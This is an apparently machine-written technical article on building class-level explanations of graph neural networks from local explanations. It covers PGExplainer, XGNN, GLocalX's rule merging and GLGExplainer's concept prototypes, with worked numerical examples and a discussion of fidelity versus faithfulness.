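# Class-level explanations of graph neural networks built from local explanations, and how far they can be trusted

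## Graph classifiers, local explanations and class-level explanations

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. Molecules are the standard example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. After training on compounds with known effects, a GNN can assign a new compound to a class such as "mutagenic", meaning that it causes genetic mutations, but it gives no reason for the prediction. A local explainer is an algorithm that explains the prediction for a single graph, usually by marking the subgraph responsible for it. That subgraph is the local explanation. A class-level explanation, which many papers call global or model-level, describes what makes the model assign a given class across all graphs. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to build class-level explanations by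 aggregation, which means grouping, merging or summarising many local explanations. The main dispute is whether the results describe the model or only agree with its outputs.

### From a graph to a class

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, divide one layer of a GNN into three steps. For every edge, the layer computes a message from the vectors of the two nodes at its ends. For every node $i$, it aggregates the messages from the neighbours $N_i$, for instance by adding them up. Then it updates the node's vector from the aggregate and the old vector:

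$$m_{ij} = \text{Message}(h_i, h_j), \quad m_i = \text{Aggregate}(\{m_{ij} : j \in N_i\}), \quad h_i^{\text{new}} = \text{Update}(m_i, h_i)$$

In a small example, a nitrogen atom is bonded to one carbon and two oxygens. The nitrogen and oxygens form a nitro group (NO2), which appears often in this literature. Each atom starts with a vector of three numbers, for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in that order, with a 1 for its own element and 0s elsewhere. The message is the neighbour's vector, and aggregation and update are both plain addition, with no learned weights.

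| Atom | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 4, 4) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

After one layer, the nitrogen's vector in effect describes its surroundings: one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens. The oxygens are two bonds away from the carbon, so information about them reaches the carbon's vector only in layer 2, through the nitrogen. A GNN with more layers uses information from more distant nodes. A node's computation tree is the tree of neighbours, and neighbours' neighbours, from which the GNN computes that node's vector.

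To classify the whole graph, the network combines the node vectors into one, a step called pooling. *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) tests the three usual pooling methods: sum, mean and maximum. In the example, the sum is (6, 10, 12). A final stage maps the pooled vector to a probability for each class. If that stage simply applied the weights −1, 0 and 1, the score would be −6 + 12 = 6, which the logistic function would turn into a probability of 0.998 for "mutagenic". A real network has learned weights at every step and dozens of numbers per node, so nobody can tell from the pooled vector which atoms produced the answer.

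### BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity

Two datasets recur in nearly every test of class-level explanations. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, built BAMultiShapes to find out whether an explainer can cope with logical combinations. It has 1,000 random graphs of the Barabási–Albert type, which grow by attaching each new node preferentially to nodes that already have many edges. To these the authors attached up to three kinds of motif, a motif being a small recurring subgraph: a house (a square with a triangular roof), a grid and a wheel. Class 1 means exactly two kinds of motif. Class 0 covers everything else: no motif, one kind, or all three. With H, G and W for the presence of each motif, class 1 is

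$$(H \land G \land \lnot W) \lor (H \land W \land \lnot G) \lor (G \land W \land \lnot H)$$

The presence of a house is therefore no evidence for either class. Of the four combinations that include a house, two belong to class 1 (house and grid, house and wheel) and two to class 0 (house alone, all three motifs).

Mutagenicity is a real dataset of 4,337 molecules, each labelled by whether it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, the basis of the standard Ames test. According to *Interpreting linear support vector machine models with heat map molecule coloring*, 2,401 of the compounds are mutagenic and 1,936 are not, so a classifier that always answered "mutagenic" would be right 55 per cent of the time. An average molecule has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds.

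The best-known cue for mutagenicity is the nitro group. Luo and colleagues add the amine group, NH2, and Azzolin and colleagues note that mutagenicity tends to be higher in molecules that have at least three fused rings than in molecules with only one or two. The chemists who compiled the data derived 29 toxicophores from it, which are substructures associated with toxicity, and used them to classify an external test set with 85 per cent accuracy. Armgaan and colleagues point to eight general toxicophores that together identify 75 per cent of the mutagens. A rule based only on the nitro group therefore leaves out much of the chemistry of mutagenicity, though it may still describe some GNN well.

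The dataset names are easy to confuse. MUTAG properly denotes a different collection of only 188 molecules, with about 18 atoms each, but Luo and colleagues use "MUTAG" for Mutagenicity, the set of 4,337, and *MAGE* (2024), a later method that generates class-level explanations, lists it as "Mutag". Mutagenic molecules are class 1 in MUTAG but class 0 in Mutagenicity.

The GNNs under study also make mistakes. The Mutagenicity model of Azzolin and colleagues reaches 86 per cent accuracy on test molecules, and those of Armgaan and colleagues reach between 75 and 80 per cent. An explanation of a model has to account for its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

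### What a local explainer returns

PGExplainer, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, assigns every edge of a graph a weight between 0 and 1. A high weight means that the edge matters to the GNN's prediction. The aim behind the weights is to find a subgraph $G_s$ that shares as much information as possible with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_s} \; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_s)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The GNN is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find a subgraph that leaves little uncertainty about the prediction when it is the GNN's only input. Trying every subgraph is impractical because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidates, or about two billion for an average Mutagenicity molecule.

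PGExplainer avoids the search by treating each edge as a separate coin toss and learning how to weight the coins. For the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, a small neural network takes the two nodes' final GNN vectors and outputs a number $\omega_{ij}$. During training the method adds random noise $\varepsilon$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes the edge's weight as

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

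where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With $\tau = 1$ and the middling draw $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an edge with $\omega = 2$ gets weight 0.88 and an edge with $\omega = -2$ gets 0.12. A lucky draw of $\varepsilon = 0.9$ lifts the weaker edge to 0.55, so training also tries out subgraphs that the explainer currently rates as poor. The GNN then runs on the weighted graph, a loss compares its prediction with the one for the intact graph, and the gradient of that loss adjusts the small network. Two further penalties favour small explanations and weights near 0 or 1.

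One such network serves all graphs. This is the main difference from the older *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which learns a new mask over edges and node features for each prediction and thresholds it to get a small subgraph. A trained PGExplainer needs only one pass over the edges of a new graph, and Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times. They also say it gives a global view of the model. The shared network does learn from many graphs, but it still outputs a separate set of edge weights for each one, which doesn't show what the graphs in a class have in common.

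Turning edge weights into a subgraph requires a cutoff. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, treat this as a general problem because most explainers output continuous importance scores, on scales that vary with the model and the graph. Luo and colleagues displayed the top $k$ edges, setting $k$ to the number of edges in the known motif for synthetic data and to 10 for molecules. Azzolin and colleagues object that this rule assumes the motif is already known. It also works badly on graphs that lack the motif or have a different number of copies. A nitro group with its bond to the rest of the molecule has three edges, so if a molecule has one nitro group and nothing else of interest, the top ten must include seven irrelevant edges.

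They instead keep only the edges whose weights are above a threshold, and count each connected component that remains as one local explanation. A molecule with two nitro groups at opposite ends can then yield two separate subgraphs. For BAMultiShapes, they set the threshold separately for each graph by sorting the weights from high to low and cutting at the first drop of at least 40 per cent. For example, weights of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.31 and 0.30 would leave three edges. For Mutagenicity, they chose the threshold that best recovered the known motifs over all molecules, so chemical knowledge influences the local explanations before they are aggregated.

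The usual test of a local explainer has a related weakness, because it checks explanations against facts about the data, which may differ from what the GNN relies on. Luo and colleagues treated the edges of nitro and amine groups as the correct answer for mutagenic molecules and checked whether PGExplainer ranked them above the other edges. On graph classification, PGExplainer improved on the best earlier method by up to 24.7 per cent in AUC, a measure of ranking quality. They faulted GNNExplainer for marking carbon rings in one example, because rings occur in both classes and so do not distinguish them. But if the GNN relied on rings, the rings would be the right explanation of its behaviour, and this test would count them as an error.

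### What a class-level explanation adds

Running PGExplainer over Mutagenicity produces thousands of annotated molecules. A chemist who wants to know what the GNN has learned must look through them and find the pattern unaided. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) argue for model-level explanations because they avoid this effort, while granting that such explanations are less precise about any single case. Lv and Chen (2023), in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, add that an overall description lets domain experts catch systematic errors before a model is deployed.

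Class-level explanations save labour, but the stronger reason for them is that inspecting local explanations one at a time cannot recover some class rules. Even if a local explainer works perfectly on BAMultiShapes, its subgraphs for both class 0 and class 1 will include houses, grids and wheels. The rule depends on which motifs occur together and which are absent, so a class-level explanation has to express combinations of motifs.

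A class-level explanation also has to separate the classes, which a convincing local explanation need not do. Lv and Chen give an example from the small MUTAG set, where GNNExplainer returned a carbon ring with a nitro group attached as an explanation for the mutagenic class. The GNN gave this fragment alone a score of 0.99998 for "mutagenic". The fragment occurs in 91.2 per cent of the mutagenic molecules but also in 84.1 per cent of the non-mutagenic ones, so it is nearly useless as a rule for the class.

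One way to get a class-level explanation is aggregation. GLGExplainer, the method of Azzolin and colleagues, takes this route by clustering PGExplainer's subgraphs and fitting a Boolean formula over the clusters. The alternative does without the dataset's graphs and generates a synthetic graph that maximises the class score. XGNN was the first method to do this for GNNs. For a trained classifier $f$ and a class $c$ it looks for

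$$G^* = \arg\max_G P(f(G) = c)$$

Researchers who explain image classifiers solve the same problem by adjusting pixel values in small steps along the gradient. This doesn't work directly for edges, which are either present or absent, so Yuan and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a graph generator. The generator starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom. At each step it adds one edge, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new one of a permitted type. The reward is the GNN's probability for class $c$ minus the probability given by an even guess across classes, plus the average score of ten trial completions of the graph. A penalty is subtracted for breaking validity rules, such as an atom's maximum number of bonds. If the total reward is negative, the generator undoes the step.

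On an artificial dataset of graphs with and without cycles, the graphs that XGNN generated for the class "cyclic" always contained cycles, and those for "acyclic" never did. On MUTAG, it generated carbon rings and nitro groups for the mutagenic class. For the non-mutagenic class it generated graphs with chlorine, which suggested that the GNN associated chlorine with that class. But when Yuan and colleagues started the generator from other atoms, it also found graphs with chlorine that the GNN classified as mutagenic. They took this as a possible flaw in the GNN. The result also shows that a single high-scoring graph is a limited explanation, because it doesn't show which of its parts are necessary or which other graphs would score as high.

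The generated graph also need not resemble anything real. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may not be actual compounds, and Lv and Chen reproduce an XGNN output in which oxygen atoms have four and six bonds, although oxygen can form only two. On BAMultiShapes, Azzolin and colleagues could not get XGNN to produce any graph for class 0 with a confidence of at least 0.5. They deliberately changed few of its settings, so this result applies to XGNN in nearly its default configuration. Even if XGNN had produced such a graph, a single ideal graph would explain class 0 poorly, because the class includes both plain random graphs and graphs with all three motifs.

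Aggregation avoids the problem of impossible molecules because it builds explanations from subgraphs of real inputs. It can also combine these subgraphs with "and", "or" and "not". However, it inherits any errors the local explainer made.

### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

A class-level rule is itself a classifier, because it takes a graph and returns a class. Its fidelity is the share of graphs on which the rule and the model return the same class. Armgaan and colleagues use the word this way for GNNs, which fits the broader definition in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), the extent to which an interpretable model imitates a black box. The rule's accuracy is the share of graphs on which it returns the true label.

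Suppose a GNN classifies eight out of ten molecules correctly. A rule that reproduces all ten of its answers has fidelity 1.0 and accuracy 0.8. Another rule that classifies all ten molecules correctly has accuracy 1.0 and fidelity 0.8, so it is a worse explanation of the GNN even though it predicts the molecules' true classes better.

The score also depends on how one decides whether a graph contains a motif from the rule. Data-grounded fidelity, which tests for the actual subgraphs shown to the reader, can be lower than fidelity computed on a method's internal symbols. Terms also vary between papers. Proszewska and Siddharth describe fidelity metrics for local explanations that measure a different quantity, namely how altering the graph according to the explanation changes the model's output. Lv and Chen define the "faithfulness" of a subgraph as the score the GNN gives it in isolation,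 and by that measure the ring with the nitro group is almost perfect.

An explanation is faithful, in the sense used here, if it names what the model actually uses. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately mirrors the underlying model, and says it can fail by leaving out something that matters or by including something that does not. An explanation can have either fault and still match the model's outputs. Suppose a GNN answers "mutagenic" exactly when a molecule has a nitro group, and it is tested on 100 molecules that each have either both a nitro group and fused rings or neither. The rule "mutagenic if and only if the molecule has fused rings" matches the GNN on all 100 molecules, but it names a feature the GNN does not use and omits the one it does.

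| Molecules | Nitro group | Fused rings | GNN's answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| 60 | no | no | non-mutagenic | non-mutagenic |
| A new one | no | yes | non-mutagenic | mutagenic |

The rule has a fidelity of 1.0 on the 100 molecules, even though it is based on a feature that plays no part in the GNN's decision. Exposing this error requires a molecule that has only one of the two features, so testing more molecules of the same kind would not help.

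*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same point about models that predict whether an offender will be arrested again. Most of these models depend explicitly on age and criminal history, but not on race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that predicts arrest from race could imitate such a model fairly well while misdescribing what it computes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says this is common because variables often correlate, so explanation models often depend on different variables from the black box. Molecules contain many such correlations. For example, the nitro group in a mutagenic compound is often attached to a ring.

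The natural remedy is to edit the graphs, for example by deleting the nitro group, keeping the rings and running the GNN again. This helps, but Proszewska and Siddharth warn that most such evaluations ignore that deleting part of a molecule can leave a graph unlike anything in the training data. The GNN's answer may then change because the input is unusual, whatever role the deleted part played. Without such tests, fidelity can show that a rule is not a full account of the model, for instance when the two disagree on a third of the graphs. It cannot confirm that a rule is right, because a rule that agrees with the model on every graph may still name the wrong thing, like the one about fused rings.

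## GLocalX: merging local decision rules into a global rule set

*GLocalX* (2021) is a forerunner of the aggregation methods for GNNs. It works on tabular data, where every instance is a row with the same columns, such as age or income, and a local explanation can be a short if-then rule about those columns. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues defined the problem of turning many such rules into a few that describe the whole model, and proposed an algorithm that solves it by repeated merging. The algorithm treats the model as a black box, using only its outputs.

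### The local-to-global problem

Let $b$ be a black box that assigns each row to one of two classes. A local explanation is a rule $e = P \rightarrow y$, where $P$ is a list of premises joined by "and" and $y$ is the class. Each premise restricts one feature, for example to ages between 20 and 40. A rule covers a row if the row satisfies all its premises. Given local explanations $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the local-to-global problem is to find a function $g$ such that the rule set

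$$E = g(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

describes the overall logic by which $b$ makes decisions. The definition leaves open what it takes to describe that logic. In their experiments, Setzu and colleagues measure fidelity, the number of rules and the average number of premises, so they test whether a short rule set agrees with the model's outputs.

The local rules come from LORE, which was introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). To explain one row, LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial rows near it, labels them with the black box's predictions and trains a decision tree on them. The path the original row takes through the tree becomes the rule.

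GLocalX relies on three assumptions, which Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) stated in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*:

1. Explanations should be logical rules, because logic is close to the language in which people reason.
2. However complex the model is overall, its decision boundary near any one instance is probably simple enough for a rule to capture.
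3. Similar instances have similar explanations, and similar explanations can combine into more general ones.

The original tests of LORE provide some direct evidence for the assumption of local simplicity. A single tree trained on all the test instances matched the black box on the explained instance about as often as LORE did, but LORE did considerably better on the other measures. Pedreschi and colleagues also argue that if the boundary were complicated around every training point, or if any two points needed very different explanations, the model would probably have overfitted, and they consider only models that have not. Their argument makes it plausible that neighbouring instances have similar explanations, but it doesn't show that one broader rule can replace two similar rules, as GLocalX requires.

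### The algorithm

GLocalX begins with one rule set per local rule and then repeats these steps:

1. It computes the similarity of every pair of rule sets and sorts the pairs.
2. It samples a batch of rows, 128 in the experiments.
3. It merges the most similar pair, using the batch to find out where the rules agree and conflict.
4. It accepts the merged set if the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that weighs fit against complexity, is no worse than for the two sets side by side. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
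5. After a successful merge, it replaces the two old sets with the new one and starts again.

The loop ends when one set remains or no pair passes the test. GLocalX applies the criterion at every merge, whereas an earlier sketch by Pedreschi and colleagues merged everything into a single tree of explanations and then used the criterion to choose where to cut it. In a pilot on reoffending data, the earlier approach reduced about 600 LORE rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity.

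Similarity depends on which rows the rules cover. For rule sets $E_i$ and $E_j$ and a table $X$, it is the Jaccard similarity

$$\text{sim}(E_i, E_j) = \frac{|\text{cov}(E_i, X) \cap \text{cov}(E_j, X)|}{|\text{cov}(E_i, X) \cup \text{cov}(E_j, X)|}$$

where $\text{cov}(E, X)$ is the set of rows that at least one rule in $E$ covers. If one rule covers 40 rows, another covers 50 and they share 30, together they cover 60, and their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. The measure ignores both the wording of the rules and their classes. A rule about age and a rule about years in work can therefore count as near-identical if the two features rise together in the data. Two rules with opposite conclusions can also be the closest pair.

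To merge two sets, GLocalX goes through the batch row by row and collects the rules that cover each row. If they name the same class, it joins them, feature by feature:

| How the two rules treat a feature | Joined rule |
|---|---|
| Both restrict it, and the intervals overlap | The union of the intervals |
| Both restrict it, and the intervals are apart | One interval from the lowest to the highest value, gap included |
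| Only one restricts it | No restriction |

If the rules predict different classes, GLocalX keeps the one with the higher fidelity on the batch unchanged and removes the part of each interval in the other rule that overlaps with the first. *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm* (Setzu, 2022) gives an example in which GLocalX shortens a rule for ages 20 to 35 to ages 20 to 30 because it overlaps with a rule for ages 30 to 40.

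The join is deliberately looser than logical inference. A rule that follows logically from another covers only rows that the other already covers. Setzu and colleagues point out that exact inference would therefore leave the merged model as local as the original rules.

After the last merge, a filter ranks the rules by fidelity and keeps either a fixed number per class or those above a chosen percentile. The remaining rules serve as a classifier. If several rules cover a row, the most accurate one determines its class. A row that no rule covers gets the majority class.

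### One merge in numbers

Suppose a model predicts whether telephone customers will leave or stay, and two local rules explain predictions of "leave":

- Rule A: age 20 to 40 and a monthly bill of at least €50.
- Rule B: age 30 to 55 and a monthly bill of at least €40.

In a batch of 128 customers, A covers 40, B covers 50, and 30 are covered by both. Both rules restrict the same two features and the intervals overlap, so the join is "age 20 to 55 and a bill of at least €40". This rule covers the 60 customers covered by A or B, plus anyone aged 20 to 30 with a bill between €40 and €50. Suppose there are eight of these.

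The model predicts "leave" for 54 of the 60 customers and "stay" for 62 of the other 68. With "stay" as the default answer, the two separate rules agree with the model on 54 + 62 = 116 customers, a fidelity of 0.906. The effect of the merge depends on what the model predicts for the eight new ones:

| "Leave" among the eight | Agreement after the merge | Fidelity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 of 128 | 0.938 | accepted |
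| 4 | 116 of 128 | 0.906 | accepted, as a tie |
| 2 | 112 of 128 | 0.875 | rejected |

Whether to merge depends only on fidelity here, because each rule has two premises both before and after the merge. The criterion is usually $k \ln n - 2 \ln L$, where $k$ measures complexity, $n$ is the number of observations, $L$ is the likelihood of the data and lower scores are better. Setzu and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with fidelity and use average rule length as the complexity. Setzu also lists the number of rules as part of the complexity, and including it would favour the merge.

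If rule B instead has a third premise, such as a monthly contract, the join drops it and the average length falls from 2.5 premises to 2. The merge can now pass with lower fidelity, but how much lower is unclear because Setzu and colleagues describe their two substitutions in words and give no formula. If their quantities go directly into the usual formula with $n = 128$, half a premise changes the score by 0.5 × 4.85 = 2.4 points, while fidelity can contribute at most 2. The test would then accept any loss of fidelity if the average length fell by half a premise. They may have scaled the terms differently, which would change how strict the test is.

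### Rows that no local rule covered

Neither A nor B explained the eight customers in the example. Joined rules generally extend to such rows, because each rule describes a box, and the smallest box around two overlapping boxes has corners that belong to neither. These corners take up a larger share of the joined box as the number of premises grows. Suppose that on each of $k$ features both rules span 60 per cent of the joined interval and overlap in the middle fifth. Together they fill $2 \times 0.6^k - 0.2^k$ of the joined box, which is 68 per cent for two features but only 26 per cent for four, about the average number of premises in GLocalX's rules. The number of actual rows in the corners depends on the data.

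A join can also fill the gap between two intervals. In Setzu's example, ages 15 to 20 and 25 to 40 become 15 to 40, although neither rule covers a person of 22. This should not happen in the published pseudocode, because GLocalX joins only rules that cover the same row, so their intervals must overlap. Dropped premises remain a problem, because two agreeing rules with no feature in common would join into a rule without premises, which covers every row.

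The acceptance test is the first safeguard. It works in the example because eight of the 128 rows in the batch fall in the new region. When the region is small, a batch usually contains no rows from it, and the merge then shows no loss of fidelity. If 8 of 6,837 rows lie in the region, about 86 per cent of batches of 128 contain none of them.

The filter comes second and removes whole rules. It can discard a merged rule that is wrong on many rows, but it can't trim the inaccurate part of a rule that does well elsewhere. Neither safeguard generates new rows inside the added region and runs the black box on them, although Setzu and colleagues assume they can query the model at will. The later *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by fitting the smallest box around observed examples, so a rule does not reach beyond the region those examples span.

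The cut errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the weaker rule covers ages 20 to 60 and bills up to €100, and the stronger one covers ages 40 to 80 and bills from €50 to €150. They conflict on only a quarter of the weaker rule's box. But the cut trims both features and leaves the weaker rule with only ages 20 to 40 and bills up to €50, another quarter of the box. The remaining half loses its explanation even though the rules don't conflict there.

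Fidelity on existing rows can miss these changes. Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, propose a stricter measure. For each row $x$ they take two altered versions: $p(x)$, a pared-down row that the black box $B$ still puts in the same class, and $n(x)$, a slightly changed row that it puts in another. A transparent model $T$ is consistent with the local explanation of $x$ only if

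$$T(x) = B(x), \quad T(p(x)) = B(x) \quad \text{and} \quad T(n(x)) \neq B(x)$$

and its score is the share of rows that meet all three conditions. Take a customer aged 27 with a bill of €52, and suppose the model switches to "stay" when the bill falls to €47. Rule A captures the switch, because it requires at least €50. The merged rule predicts "leave" in both cases, so it matches the model on the original customer and fails the consistency test. The experiments on GLocalX include no such test.

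### Fidelity and size in the experiments

Setzu and colleagues used four datasets: Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), COMPAS (risk of reoffending), German (good and bad borrowers), and Diva (a private Italian dataset on tax fraud). They split each dataset into rows for training the black box, for local explanation and merging, and for testing. Adult had 6,837 rows for explanation and 2,930 for testing, while German had only 209 and 89. The black boxes were deep neural networks, random forests and support vector machines on Adult and COMPAS, but only random forests on German and Diva, giving eight combinations of dataset and model.

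For comparison, the authors trained three interpretable models directly on the black box's answers: a full decision tree, a tree with at most four levels, and the rule learner CPAR. They also tested the set of all local rules without any merging. Setzu gives the averages over the eight combinations:

| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Premises per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 0.851 | 8.5 | 4.28 |
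| GLocalX without data | 0.835 | 9.5 | 4.79 |
| Tree with at most four levels | 0.855 | 29.1 | 2.64 |
| CPAR | 0.866 | 91.6 | 3.06 |
| Full decision tree | 0.875 | 1,036.5 | 6.60 |
| All local rules, unmerged | 0.768 | 2,660.2 | 4.14 |

GLocalX's advantage is its smaller rule set, which has 36 premises in total, against about 77 for the small tree. The tree matches GLocalX's fidelity without using local explanations, so merging thousands of local rules brings no gain in agreement with the model's outputs.

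The improvement over the unmerged rules comes mostly from COMPAS, where it ranges from 13 to 21 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 points on the other datasets. The unmerged rules may also be a weak baseline. For all three Adult models and for German, they have exactly the same fidelity as GLocalX without data (0.880, 0.876, 0.854 and 0.766), possibly because both methods predict the majority class for nearly every row. The paper reports no majority-class baseline to check this.

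In the "without data" setting, GLocalX still receives an estimate of how the features are distributed, along with the local rules. It uses this estimate to draw an artificial table of the same size as the missing one. The largest loss of fidelity was about three points. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge of the distribution is necessary, because without it there would be no way to measure whether a merge helps.

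The test with few local rules used random samples of 1 to 80 per cent of the available rules, or 20 to 80 per cent on the German dataset, with ten samples for each share. Fidelity changed little across the shares, while the global rule set grew with the number of local rules. Being able to use fewer local rules is useful in practice because LORE must query the black box many times to produce each one.

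Even a short rule set can be hard to interpret. For the random forest on COMPAS, GLocalX reduced 1,515 rules to six with a fidelity of 0.86. Three of the six are special cases of others and add no coverage. The broadest rules classify men under 45 with at least four prior offences as non-recidivist, and anyone with a past prison time below 8 as recidivist. This is the reverse of what one would expect, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages, in which people covered by the recidivist rules have 9.89 prior offences and those covered by the non-recidivist rules have 2.75. The rules do not mention race, but 70 per cent of the recidivist group are African-American, compared with 50 per cent of the non-recidivist group.

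The GLocalX paper also suggests that the rules could replace the black box. Measured against the true labels, however, the small tree was more accurate than the rules on all four datasets, with 0.894 against 0.792 on Adult.

### Does merging do the work?

The composition assumption would be well supported if merged rules did better than the local rules they came from. The comparison with the unmerged set doesn't establish this, because GLocalX filters rules as well as merging them, and the unmerged set is also unfiltered. Filtering clearly affects fidelity. Setzu and colleagues report that keeping the top quarter of the merged rules gave an average fidelity of 0.830 with 31 rules, while keeping the top tenth gave 0.847 with 11.5 rules. They attribute the improvement to removing poor rules that had passed the acceptance test because they happened to do well on a single batch.

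A fairer test would filter the original local rules in the same way but not merge them. *Global Explanations with Local Scoring* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, does roughly this. It scores each local rule for relevance and uses the scores to extract a global set, but it isn't among the baselines for GLocalX.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) compares GLocalX with a method that selects a small subset of local explanations and leaves them unchanged. The method's greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that most improves the fit to the black box and the share of rows explained well enough. On several datasets, five of 500 local models came close to or exceeded the fidelity of the full set. On Adult, with LORE rules as input, the method performed about as well as GLocalX and ran in seconds, whereas GLocalX took hundreds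 or thousands of seconds. GLocalX has to sort about 23 million pairs of rules in its first round on the 6,837 Adult rules. Seppäläinen and colleagues warn against reading much into the fidelity comparison, because LORE's rules are weak predictors and every method could match the full set with very few of them.

Local explanations of tabular models thus seem highly redundant, which fits the claim that similar instances have similar explanations. There is little support so far for the further claim that combining two rules into a broader one is better than keeping the better of the two.

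### Why subgraphs do not fit

Azzolin and colleagues note that GLocalX does not readily apply to GNNs because it requires local explanations to be logical rules. Its similarity measure would still work for subgraphs. If 40 molecules contain one subgraph, 50 contain another and 30 contain both, the similarity is again 0.5, although searching a molecule for a subgraph takes more computation than comparing a number with an interval.

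The join and the cut are the main difficulty in applying GLocalX to graphs. Both work column by column, and a column means the same thing in every row, whereas atom 7 in one molecule does not correspond to atom 7 in another. Defining the join of two subgraphs as the largest part they share can lose differences that determine the class. The classes in BAMultiShapes depend on the difference between a house and a grid, but both contain a square, so a rule about squares would match both. Defining the join as the smallest graph that contains both subgraphs would make the rule narrower than either original, because fewer graphs contain it. A cut should make a rule narrower, but subtracting one subgraph from another can broaden it. For example, removing the nitro group from a ring with a nitro group leaves the ring, which occurs in more molecules.

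GLocalX could run on graphs if each graph were first converted to a row in a table, with a column for every motif. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) takes a similar approach for a simple type of GNN that classifies single nodes. It replaces the nodes in each local explanation with statements about which features occur at which distance, collects these in a table of true and false values, and fits one shallow decision tree per class to the model's predictions. These statements leave out part of the structure, such as whether two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other. Using whole motifs would require first deciding which of thousands of slightly different subgraphs belong in the same column. GLGExplainer learns this grouping from the local explanations.

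## GLGExplainer: from local explanations to a Boolean formula

PGExplainer may mark one nitro group with its attached carbon and another without it, but a class-level rule has to treat both as the same thing. To do this, GLGExplainer (Azzolin et al., ICLR 2023) uses a second GNN to turn each local explanation into a vector, and subgraphs with nearby vectors share a symbol, called a concept. A small logic network then learns which combinations of concepts correspond to each class the original GNN predicts. The output is one Boolean formula per class.

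### From edge weights to subgraphs

GLGExplainer accepts any local explainer that yields a subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues chose PGExplainer because its edge weights can identify several disconnected motifs in one graph. On BAMultiShapes and a third dataset of hospital contacts, they sorted the edge weights and cut the list at the first drop of at least 40 per cent.

This rule doesn't require knowing the true motifs, but it works only if the weights drop sharply at some point. Weights of 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.27 fall by about a third at each step, so the rule gives no cutoff, even though the last weight is less than a third of the first.

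### Prototypes and concept vectors

The second GNN, the embedder $h$, maps each local explanation to a vector $e$ of ten numbers. Its only input is the subgraph with its original node features. The same ten-dimensional space contains $m$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, which are learned points around which the local explanations gather. Each prototype defines one concept. The embedding is assigned to prototype $i$ with the weight

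$$d(p_i, e) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j}, \qquad s_j = \frac{1+\|e-p_j\|^2}{\epsilon+\|e-p_j\|^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper calls $d$ a distance function, but it is high when $e$ is close to the prototype. It also writes the weight as a softmax over the logarithms of the fractions $s_j$. A softmax exponentiates its inputs and divides each result by their sum, so the logarithms cancel and the weight is the same.

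If two prototypes are at squared distances of 0.1 and 4, the fractions are 1.1/0.1 = 11 and 5/4 = 1.25, ignoring $\epsilon$. They add up to 12.25, so the weights are 11/12.25 ≈ 0.90 and 1.25/12.25 ≈ 0.10.

The weights always add up to 1, even for a subgraph that resembles none of the prototypes. For example, a subgraph at squared distances of 100 and 400 from two prototypes gets weights of 0.502 and 0.498. Discretisation then sets the largest weight to 1 and the others to 0, so this outlier receives the same symbol as a subgraph right next to the first prototype. Discretisation has no useful gradient, which would normally stop the training, so GLGExplainer uses the "straight-through" trick. It computes the prediction from the discretised vector and the gradient from the original one.

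A graph usually has several local explanations, and max-pooling combines them by taking the largest value in each position. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and one other marked fragment, and the concepts are "other" and "nitro" in that order. The rounded vectors (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) become (1, 1), the graph's concept vector, which lists the concepts counted as present in the graph. It does not record how many nitro groups there were.

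### Entropy-based logic explained networks

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues introduced the logic network in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) as a classifier that produces its own explanations. Its inputs are concepts with known meanings, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and its first layer is built to rely on only a few of them.

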